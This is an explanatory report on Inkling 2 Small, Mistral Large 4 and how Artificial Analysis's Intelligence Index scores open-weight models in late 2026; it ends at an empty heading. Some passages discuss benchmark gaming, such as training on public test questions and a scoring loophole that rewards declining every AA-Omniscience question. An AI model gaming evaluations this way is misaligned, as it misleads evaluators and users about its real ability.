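# Inkling 2 Small and Mistral Large 4: the highest-scoring open-weight AI models outside China in autumn 2026

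## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

On 5 November 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched Inkling 2 Small, but only as an online service. It promised to publish the model's weights, the file of numbers people need to run a model on their own machines, later. The same day, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, gave Inkling 2 Small a score of 31 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis said that once the weights were out, it would be the highest-scoring open-weight model from any developer outside China. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, held that position at the time. It scored 26 on the same version of the index, 5.0.1, according to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026).

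So on the day itself the lead had not yet changed hands. The public could not download Inkling 2 Small, and Maier was still right, on 9 November, to call Mistral Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China. The events that matter fall within a little over five weeks:

- 6 October: Mistral opens a public preview of Mistral Large 4 on its own service and promises the weights by the end of the month.
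- 27 October: Artificial Analysis brings out version 5 of its Intelligence Index.
- 29 October: Mistral publishes the weights of an improved Mistral Large 4.
- 5 November: Thinking Machines launches Inkling 2 Small without its weights, and Artificial Analysis scores it at 31.
- About 12 November: Thinking Machines publishes the weights of Inkling 2 Small.

Artificial Analysis changed its tests with the new version on 27 October, so comparing scores from before and after that date can mislead. On 9 October, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported a score of 38 for the preview of Mistral Large 4 on version 4.3. The finished model scores 26 on version 5.0.1, although Mistral says it had improved a good deal since the preview. Inkling Small, the predecessor of Inkling 2 Small, fell further, from 40 in July to 13. Both drops came from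 the change in tests, not from the models getting worse. A reader who compares Mistral's old 38 with Inkling 2 Small's 31 would wrongly conclude that Mistral Large 4 is the higher-scoring model.

### The three organisations

Artificial Analysis compares AI models and the companies that host them on quality, price and speed, and publishes the results on its site, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. In its year-end report for 2025, it advertised subscriptions for AI labs and other enterprises from $3,000 a quarter, and a launch-support service that offers a lab performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation" for a new model. A lab can therefore be a paying customer of the company that ranks it, which is a conflict of interest. This doesn't show that any particular score is wrong, and Artificial Analysis also has a good deal to lose if people stop trusting its measurements.

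Thinking Machines Lab is a San Francisco company (Artificial Analysis, *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling*, 2026) founded by Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI. It released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It also runs Tinker, a platform on which customers fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on their own examples. Axios, in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), described the company as more interested in this kind of customisation than in beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, so it is a little surprising that it reached the top of a ranking four months later.

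Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral, the older of the two companies, in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company has released open models since Mistral 7B later that year, and that its models have generally trailed the best American systems.

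### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which IBM describes as the numerical settings that a model learns during training. These numbers are commonly called weights. Anyone with the weights file can run the model, study it, or train it further without going through the developer's servers.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed.

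The difference between open and closed weights matters in practice to some customers. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that nobody can cut off access like this once a model's weights are public. Stock has a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim is true for anyone who already has a copy of the weights and the machines to run them.

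Inkling 2 Small was pending release from 5 November until its weights were published, meaning that Thinking Machines had promised the weights but customers could use the model only on Tinker. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (Thinking Machines, 2026) gave the intended date as "next week", after outside testers had finished their safety work. At launch, Artificial Analysis classed the model as proprietary and the release date as unconfirmed. It was less strict when it announced version 5 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), where it named Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the top open-weight model and noted that the weights were not yet out. Readers of its rankings therefore have to check which models can be downloaded.

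"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although people often use the two interchangeably. In software, it means the source code is public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the program for any purpose. For an AI model, strict definitions also require the training code and a proper account of the training data, because the weights alone do not show how to build the model again.

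Mistral Large 4 falls short on its licence, which Mistral calls the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight licence. Maier explains that it is a modified form of the very permissive MIT licence and allows people to download, modify and use the model commercially. But a company that wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no such restriction. It had used the same licence for the first Inkling, but Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in what the company published about that model's training data. "Open-weight" is therefore the safer term for both families.

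### Tokens, parameters and experts

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and services charge by the token. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, while Thinking Machines charges $0.30 and $1.00. The cost of a task depends as much on the number of tokens as on the price of each. On an average task in the Intelligence Index, Inkling 2 Small produces about 150,000 output tokens, roughly the length of a novel and about four times what Inkling Small produced.

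Inkling 2 Small and Mistral Large 4 are both mixture-of-experts models. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Maier writes that the router in Mistral Large 4 sends each token through 4 of 128 experts, and that one further expert processes every token.

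Such a model therefore has two sizes. The total parameter count determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model. The active parameter count, which is the number of parameters the model uses for one token, largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

| | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | 31 | 26 |
| Total parameters | 594 billion | about 1.05 trillion |
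| Active parameters | 17 billion | 49 billion |
| Active share of total | about 3% | about 5% |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight |
| Weights public from | about 12 November 2026 | 29 October 2026 |

The higher-scoring model is thus a little over half the size of the other in total, and does about a third of the work per token. (Published counts differ slightly. Mistral gave 1 trillion and 49 billion in its October announcement, and the active count rises to 52 billion if one includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.)

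Anyone with a server full of data-centre chips, or the money to rent one, can run either model. At one byte per parameter, a common way of storing them, Inkling 2 Small takes up about 594 gigabytes and Mistral Large 4 more than a terabyte. Inkling 2 Small is "small" only relative to its own family. It has more than twice the 276 billion total parameters of Inkling Small, but fewer than the 975 billion of the first Inkling.

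### Reasoning effort and reinforcement learning

Current models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much of this they do. Higher effort uses more tokens, so it costs more and takes longer. Mistral offers low, medium and high, with high as the default. Inkling 2 Small also has variable effort.

The effort setting can change a score by far more than the five points between these two models. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, at 35 on low effort and 58 on max, while the average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting, and any comparison between two models depends partly on the settings used.

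Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving it tasks and feedback on its attempts, then adjusting its weights so that approaches that worked become more likely. Developers usually apply it after a longer first stage in which the model learns to predict text. It suits programming well because software can automatically check whether code runs and passes its tests.

Both companies credit reinforcement learning with much of their recent progress. Mistral spent three more weeks on it between the preview of Mistral Large 4 and the release of the model's weights. It reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. The 28% comes from Mistral's own testing, so the size of the increase is less certain than the final score. Thinking Machines attributes Inkling 2 Small's gains partly to a large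 reinforcement-learning run, which included hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and partly to more efficient training in the earlier stage.

### "Highest-scoring" and "outside China"

"Highest-scoring" refers to a single index from Artificial Analysis, which chose the tests and their weights. The company's methodology says that the index has limitations and may not apply directly to every use, but maintains that no other single measure compares models as usefully. A buyer who cares about one kind of work could reasonably rank the two models the other way round. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's nine tests, Inkling 2 Small scores 13%, while Mistral reports 41% for its model. Mistral's figure comes from a separate Artificial Analysis ranking of coding agents, and the two set-ups may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

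The claim holds only outside China, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. When version 5 launched, two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, one point more than Inkling 2 Small scored nine days later. Mistral said in its October announcement that its model significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the US or Europe. As Maier remarks, that wording leaves out the strongest competitors.

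In either form, the phrase describes where the developer is based, which is not necessarily where everything in the model came from. Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 4 from scratch on European infrastructure. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training the first Inkling.

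## How the Intelligence Index turns nine tests into one score

Some of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index count three times as much as others, and Artificial Analysis often changes both the tests and their weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists seven versions between 4.0 in January 2026 and 5.0.1 in November, and the index has since been updated to 5.0.2.

### From version 4 to version 5

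Version 4.0 dropped three well-known tests, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, because the leading models had largely mastered them. Researchers call such tests saturated, meaning that every strong model gets nearly everything right and the scores can no longer be used to distinguish them. The replacements were AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge; CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems; and GDPval-AA, in which models produced the documents, slides and spreadsheets that professionals make at work. VentureBeat considered GDPval-AA the most significant of the three.

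Version 4.1, in June, gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a command line instead of writing a single answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests and removed one, and the "Agents" category's share of the index rose from 25% to 34%. An August patch, which mainly introduced new grading models, raised scores slightly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

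In September, saturation was still one reason for change, and gaming had become another. A developer can train a model on a public test's questions deliberately, or by accident when copies end up in the web text the model learns from. The model then does better on the test than on similar work it has never seen. A private test set, whose questions or answers stay unpublished, makes this much harder.

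Version 4.2, released on 4 September, removed GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, and added AA-Briefcase (private tasks) and GDP.pdf (public tasks). Artificial Analysis (2026) said private tasks then made up 40% of the index, double the previous share. Three days later, version 4.3 added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Artificial Analysis said this raised the private share to 45%.

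These revisions changed scores substantially. Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 in August to 51 on version 4.3. The gaps between models also changed. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed about as well on the index as GPT-5.6 Sol. A day later, on version 4.2, Astra led by four points, and on version 4.3 it led by six. Artificial Analysis says it had planned the changes for months and delayed them to keep the index stable during model launches, so there is no particular reason to think it chose tests to suit OpenAI. Still, a revision produced a four-point lead overnight, which is a reason to be cautious about a five-point lead.

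Version 5, released on 27 October, was the largest revision of the year. Artificial Analysis removed three public tests (GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR) and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. It split the freed 30% of the index equally between two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a cleaned-up version called HLE-Diamond, and revised CritPt and AA-Omniscience. Only about a third of the weight stayed on unchanged tests. The share of weight on private tests rose to 60%. Version 5.0.1, which produced the scores of 31 and 26, differs from 5.0 only in how it grades CritPt.

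### The formula

Each test yields a result between 0 and 100. The index multiplies each result by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

Index = 0.15B + 0.05A + 0.05G + 0.15F + 0.10T + 0.15S + 0.10C + 0.10K + 0.05(100 − H) + 0.10L

| Symbol | Test | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight | Grading | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 1 | 15% | Elo rating, from a checklist and comparisons with other models' work | Yes |
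| A | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% | Share of objectives met; zero for breaking a guardrail | Yes |
| G | GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% | AI judge; the answer must meet every criterion | No |
| F | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% | Software tests and AI judge; zero for failing any blocking check | Yes |
| T | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% | Must pass every software test | No |
| S | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 15% | Must pass every software test | No |
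| C | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 10% | Official grading server checks the answer | Yes |
| K, H | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | 10% accuracy (K), 5% hallucination rate (H) | AI judge compares the response with the known answer | Yes |
| L | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | AI judge compares the response with the known answer | No |

The tests fall into four categories, each worth 25% of the score: knowledge work (B, A, G), coding (F, T), science (S, C) and general (K, H, L). On 2 November, Raschka (2026) calculated Mistral Large 4's category results as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is 26.05, and the official score is 26. The two don't always match so closely, because Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in the score when it first adds a model, while the rating on its website can keep changing.

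Because the tests differ in length, a single task counts for much more in some than in others. One CritPt physics problem counts for a quarter of an index point, and one HLE-Diamond exam question for a hundredth. A model could gain five points by solving 20 more CritPt problems or by answering 500 more HLE-Diamond questions correctly.

"Private" also covers several arrangements. Outsiders cannot see the scored tasks of AA-Briefcase or FrontierCode. AutomationBench-AA uses a held-out portion of a benchmark from the software company Zapier, in which models carry out office work in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and similar products. No test is private from everyone, because Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to a developer's servers to score a model that runs only there.

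### FrontierCode 2.0: would a maintainer merge the change?

FrontierCode measures whether the maintainers of an open-source software project would accept, or "merge", a model's code. Maintainers look after the project and decide which proposed changes to accept. They often reject working code because it duplicates something the project already has, or fixes a fault in one place but leaves it in another.

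More than 20 maintainers built the tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Cognition, which runs the benchmark, also sells a coding agent, Devin. The model receives a fairly informal request and has to work out the rest from the existing code. If the request describes a bug in one part of the program but doesn't mention the same bug in a parallel part, a good solution fixes both.

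Software tests and a written rubric then grade the result. Some rubric items are blocking criteria, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes as things a maintainer would treat as a hard stop in review. An attempt that fails any of them scores zero. If the code passes them all, it earns a weighted share of the whole rubric. In the index version, an attempt also scores zero if a scanner finds that the model looked up the solution. The maintainers set the standard but don't read the submissions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judges whatever the software tests cannot.

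FrontierCode 2.0 is much harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions touch 67% more files and 89% more lines of code, and its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 46%.

Artificial Analysis runs the models in its own harness, called Stirrup. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and takes it through a task, and the same model can do better in one than in another. The results from Artificial Analysis and Cognition agree to within one percentage point for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Artificial Analysis reports 28% and Cognition 19%. Artificial Analysis tested a build labelled 1017, and Cognition may have used another, so the harness is only one possible cause of the difference. A gap of nine percentage points on this test changes the index score by about 1.3 points.

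### AA-Briefcase: from ratings to index points

AA-Briefcase imitates office projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four of them, in data science, product management, banking operations and industrial strategy, with nearly 2,000 source files in total. The files include some 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, many of them messy or contradictory. The model has to use this material to produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. When the test came out in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

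There is no answer key for deciding whether one presentation is better than another, so the test uses three kinds of judgement. The first is a rubric, a list of requirements that a submission either meets or doesn't. For the other two, an AI judge compares the submission with another model's work on the same task and decides which has the better analysis and which looks more professional.

Artificial Analysis combines all this into an Elo rating, a system best known from chess that rates players by whom they beat. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The rubric results are treated as artificial matches, in which the submission that meets more of the requirements wins.

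An Elo rating has no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis has to convert it before it can go into an average:

B = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100

The scale is anchored to GPT-5.5 on medium effort, whose rating is defined as 1000. That gives B = 25, or 3.75 index points at a weight of 15%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with a rating of 1812, which gives B = 65.6, or 9.8 index points. Every 100 Elo points add 0.75 index points. Artificial Analysis chose the constants 500 and 2000 and says it may change them as models improve. A narrower range would make differences on AA-Briefcase count for more.

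The judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses all three companies' models to reduce the bias a model might have towards work from its own family. That is sensible, but the panel includes no models from Mistral, Thinking Machines or the Chinese developers. OpenAI models also serve as the AI judge on FrontierCode, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45% of the index. On the last two, the judge mostly checks answers against a key, which leaves little room for favouritism compared with grading against a rubric.

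### Terminal-Bench-Science

Researchers at Stanford University lead this test, with contributions from scientists elsewhere. Its 70 tasks come from real research: 19 from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the earth sciences. The model gets a task and a command line, and can take up to 1,000 steps. Each command times out after 30 seconds, so the model must run longer computations in the background. When it finishes, software tests check the result in a separate environment that the model cannot access.

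The model has to pass every one of those tests, and an analysis that is right except for its last step gets no credit. This rule widens the gaps between the strongest models' scores and bunches the others near zero. Artificial Analysis reported 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 13% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model available at the time. Most open-weight models scored under 10%, which adds less than 1.5 points to their index scores out of a possible 15.

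### AA-Omniscience and the model that never answers

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The model has no tools for looking anything up. Ten index points depend on accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Five depend on its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

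A model could get all five points for not hallucinating by declining every one of the 3,000 questions. It would have given no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate would be 0 out of 3,000. Artificial Analysis calculates this part of the score as one minus the hallucination rate and sets no minimum accuracy.

A model that declines every question gets none of the ten points for accuracy but all five for avoiding hallucination. A model that gets 900 questions right, gets 1,500 wrong and declines 600 scores lower. Its accuracy is 30%, worth 3 points. Its hallucination rate is 1,500 out of 2,100, or 71%, which leaves it 1.4 of the other five points, for a total of 4.4. In general, a model outscores one that declines every question only if its accuracy is more than half its hallucination rate.

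Always declining is not a good strategy, though. For a model that has declined everything so far, a right answer adds twice as much to its score as a wrong one subtracts, so answering raises its score on average whenever it has a better than one-in-three chance of being right. A model that declined every task on all nine tests would score about 5 out of 100. More realistically, a model that learns to decline more often can gain two or three index points without knowing anything new. Many users would consider that an improvement, since a confident wrong answer is often worse than none, but it is different from being able to do more.

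### What the October revision did to open-weight models

The score of the Mistral Large 4 preview fell from 38 to 25 when version 5 of the index came out, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automatically written summary of an article on the French site ActuIA, counts twelve models, all with published or promised weights, that lost 12 to 16 points.

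Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model had grown from 3 points to 12. That comparison includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. Le Fil IA points out that the gap grew from 12 points to 26 if only released weights count.

One explanation is that developers of open-weight models had trained on the old public tests, knowingly or not, and the new private ones removed that advantage. Another is that the new mix favours long agentic work, which the leading closed models do better. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, mentions both explanations without separating them.

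There is some evidence for the first. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, with 67%, but scores only 25.5% on the private FrontierCode 2.0, according to 杨. We would expect this gap if the model had learned the public test. But Terminal-Bench tasks also include detailed requirements, while FrontierCode tasks leave a lot unstated, and a model could easily be good at one and mediocre at the other.

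The larger problem for this explanation is that public tests account for more of the 12-point index gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 than private tests do. Multiplying the difference on each test by its weight gives 3.8 points from Terminal-Bench-Science and 3.1 from HLE-Diamond, which are public, and 3.1 from FrontierCode and 1.6 from CritPt, which are private. The remaining tests roughly cancel out. The contrast is sharper for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 6.9 points from Terminal-Bench-Science and 2.7 from FrontierCode.

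This isn't conclusive, because a public test can be too new for anyone to have trained on it. Terminal-Bench-Science, at version 0.1, is probably that new, but HLE-Diamond is a refined selection from an exam that has been public for well over a year. A model that had memorised the exam should have kept much of its advantage on HLE-Diamond, yet this is one of the two tests where Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leaders most.

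The second explanation fits the change in weights better. Tests in which models use tools rose from 40% of version 4.3 to 70% of version 5, while private material rose only from 45% to 60%. Reasoning effort also matters more in version 5. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on its lowest and highest settings doubled from 10 points to 20, as one would expect if the new tests reward persistence. HLE-Diamond is again an exception, because models answer it without tools.

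What HLE-Diamond and the agentic tests have in common is that they are hard, and difficulty alone may explain most of what happened. The best evidence comes from the two versions of FrontierCode, because Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists both as private and both are agentic. Cognition gives these results for the same models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
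| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

DeepSeek's gap to Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 11 points to 26 when the tasks became bigger and the standard higher, with no change in privacy and no switch to agentic work. Grok and Gemini, which are closed, lost nearly as much as the two open-weight models. On this test, at least, Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of everyone else, and open weights have little to do with it.

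Removing easy questions can widen the gap between two models' scores even when neither model has changed. CritPt v2's hard subset keeps 40 of 70 problems, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. If two models both solve those 30, but the first solves 24 of the remaining 40 and the second solves 16, they score 77% and 66% on the full set. On the hard subset they score 60% and 40%, so the gap grows from 11 points to 20.

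Mistral Large 4's loss of 13 points is not evidence that Mistral trained on public tests, though such training may well have inflated some of the old scores. For a buyer whose work resembles the easier tasks that Artificial Analysis removed, the older, narrower gap may be a better guide than the new one.

### Criticism and stated limits

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, reviewed version 5 the day after it appeared. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Lambert argues that labs have a fairly clear, if expensive, recipe for hill-climbing, which means working to push up a particular score, but that nobody has an equally good recipe for building meaningful tests at the frontier. Lambert also thinks people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is, so the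 review defends Artificial Analysis as much as it criticises it. A private test stops a lab from training on its questions, but the lab can still hill-climb by training on thousands of tasks of the same kind, and a heavily weighted test gives every lab a reason to do so.

A drawback of private tests, as Le Fil IA remarks, is that outsiders have to trust the evaluator, because they can no longer check the questions or repeat the measurement. This evaluator sells services to the labs it ranks. Anyone can rerun the public 40% of the index on a model with released weights. The best available check on the rest is whether other evaluators' tests rank the models in a similar order.

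Frequent revision makes it hard to follow progress over time, but keeping the same tests would not solve this. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that measuring all past models with a single set is a mistake. Newer models score near the maximum on old tests, and new tests are too hard to measure older models. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to put models from different periods on one continuous scale.

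Raschka uses the index as a broad check on a new model but warns against using it to explain why a model scores as it does. Training data, later fine-tuning, tools, effort settings and the model's design all affect the score, so readers cannot tell from two models' scores alone which of these caused the difference.

Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and in English, and measures image input, speech and other languages separately. Images play a small part in the index through HLE-Diamond, which has 272 questions that include one. A model that cannot take images has to answer these questions from the text alone. The index tests almost nothing in other languages, so a score of 31 or 26 tells a company very little about how well a model would handle customer service in French or Arabic.

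## July to October 2026: the open-weight field outside China and Mistral Large 4's lead

For most of 2026, being the best open-weight model outside China was a minor distinction. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without two American models released in mid-October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The distinction became worth competing for in the second half of October, when Meta, the start-up Reflection AI and Mistral each published a large new model within two weeks.

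### Before October: Inkling, Nemotron and Gemma

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July. The model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and the company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Thinking Machines said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, even among open ones, and recommended it as a base for customers to fine-tune. As a demonstration, the company had Inkling retrain itself to never use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it on Tinker and tested the result.

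Inkling Small followed on 30 July, with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), it scored 31.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, against 29.7% for the much larger Inkling. The company had started training it later, with a better mix of data, used Inkling as a teacher model for part of the training, and then added two weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Inkling remained better at factual knowledge, as expected, since a model with more parameters can store more facts.

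In July, Artificial Analysis scored Inkling Small at 40 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, within a point of Inkling. The obvious American rival was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the only other American open-weight model in Thinking Machines Lab's launch chart for Inkling. Thinking Machines compared all three models on tests that Artificial Analysis used in the index at some point that year. On GDPval-AA, the test of professional documents, Inkling Small was rated 1269, Inkling 1238 and Nemotron 1164. On a banking test, Inkling scored 23.7%, Inkling Small 15.5% and Nemotron 13.8%. Nemotron beat Inkling only on AA-Briefcase, by 870 to 839, where Inkling Small led both with 917.

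One of the two Inklings therefore probably led the open-weight field outside China from July to mid-October. But the three tests are only part of the index, and the comparison with Google's Gemma 4 is even less certain. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has about a ninth of Inkling Small's parameters, so it suits people who want to run a model on a single good computer. However, Inkling Small had just scored within a point of a model more than three times its size, so size alone is not a good reason to rule out Gemma 4.

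Whichever model it was, it was far behind the best Chinese ones. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 1514 on GDPval-AA in the same comparison, 276 points above Inkling. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges should prefer GLM-5.2's work about five times out of six.

### Muse Spark Open takes the lead

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which are expensive and have 512 gigabytes of memory each.

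Meta's claim covered only American models. By 19 October, its Muse Spark Open was also ahead of the Mistral Large 4 preview, by 39 points to 38, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 devancé d'un point par Muse Spark Open* (2026). Mistral had not yet published any weights, so Muse Spark Open would have led even with a slightly lower score. It held the lead for two weeks.

On 6 October, Mistral had said that its model significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the US or Europe. The claim was reasonable then, but nine days later it was wrong, at least on the Intelligence Index. As Lambert points out, Mistral and Reflection announced their scores first, but Meta released the weights of a higher-scoring model before either had released theirs.

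Meta had better models than Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training, which would have lowered its score by about one index point, and Meta had already released a newer closed version, 1.3. A few days earlier, it had introduced two much stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Lambert expects the licence to be the main obstacle to adoption. Companies must display "Built with Muse" on products that use the model, and those with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it isn't clear whether developers can safely use its answers to train other models.

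Reflection AI released Beam, its first open model, the day after Meta's release. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Beam has 501 billion parameters and that Reflection designed it to finish tasks with fewer tokens than other models of its size. The company was betting that customers would care more about the cost of a finished task than about small gains in capability. By the companies' own figures, neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older edition of the command-line test. Beam never led the field outside China, and Lambert calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin".

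The change to version 5 on 27 October put Meta's model and Mistral's preview level:

| Model | Weights public | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score on version 4 | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | 40 (v4.1) | 13 |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 816 billion | 42 billion | 39 (v4.3) | 25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 29 October | about 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 38 (v4.3, preview) | 25 (preview), 26 (released) |

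Version 4.1 was easier than 4.3, so Inkling Small's 40 does not put it ahead of Muse Spark Open's 39.

Version 5 of the index suited Mistral a little better because it gave much more weight to agentic work. In the October comparison that Le Fil IA summarises, the Mistral preview scored higher than Muse Spark Open on five of the ten tests, including two agentic ones, Terminal-Bench (27% against 8%) and AutomationBench (60% against 50%). The preview was less efficient, using 200 million tokens to complete the whole index against Muse Spark Open's 110 million. At launch prices, the run cost $1,607 against $1,183.

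### How Mistral built Large 4

Mistral's previous large model, Mistral Large 3, came out in December 2025 with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active (Mistral, 2025). Large 4 has over 50% more parameters in total but uses only about 20% more for each token, so the memory it needs grew much more than the computation per token.

The model accepts text and images and produces text. It can process up to a million tokens at once, about the length of six or seven novels. Mistral says that a significant share of the training data was multilingual, covering more than 160 languages and every official language of the European Union. The Intelligence Index is mostly in English, so it can reflect hardly any of this multilingual training.

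Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, gives a rounder figure of 4,000 and says training took about two months. "Le Chonk", internet slang for a very fat cat, is the model's nickname. If all 3,800 chips ran continuously for about 60 days, training used about 5.5 million chip-hours.

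Pierre Stock of Mistral told Nolan that the cluster draws 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". That is 2.6 kilowatts for each of the 3,800 chips, which is plausible if it includes the processors, networking and cooling around them. The comparison with competitors is harder to check, since most of them don't publish such figures.

商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the model as the first milestone from the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September at a valuation of over €21 billion. That money can't have paid for all of the training, because the two-month run ended before 6 October and so must have begun by early August.

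Mistral also says it used the same training environment it sells to customers as Mistral Forge. Its commercial interest in open weights is therefore similar to Thinking Machines'. Both companies offer a model for free, or nearly free, and charge for the tools and help customers need to adapt it.

### From the preview to the weights

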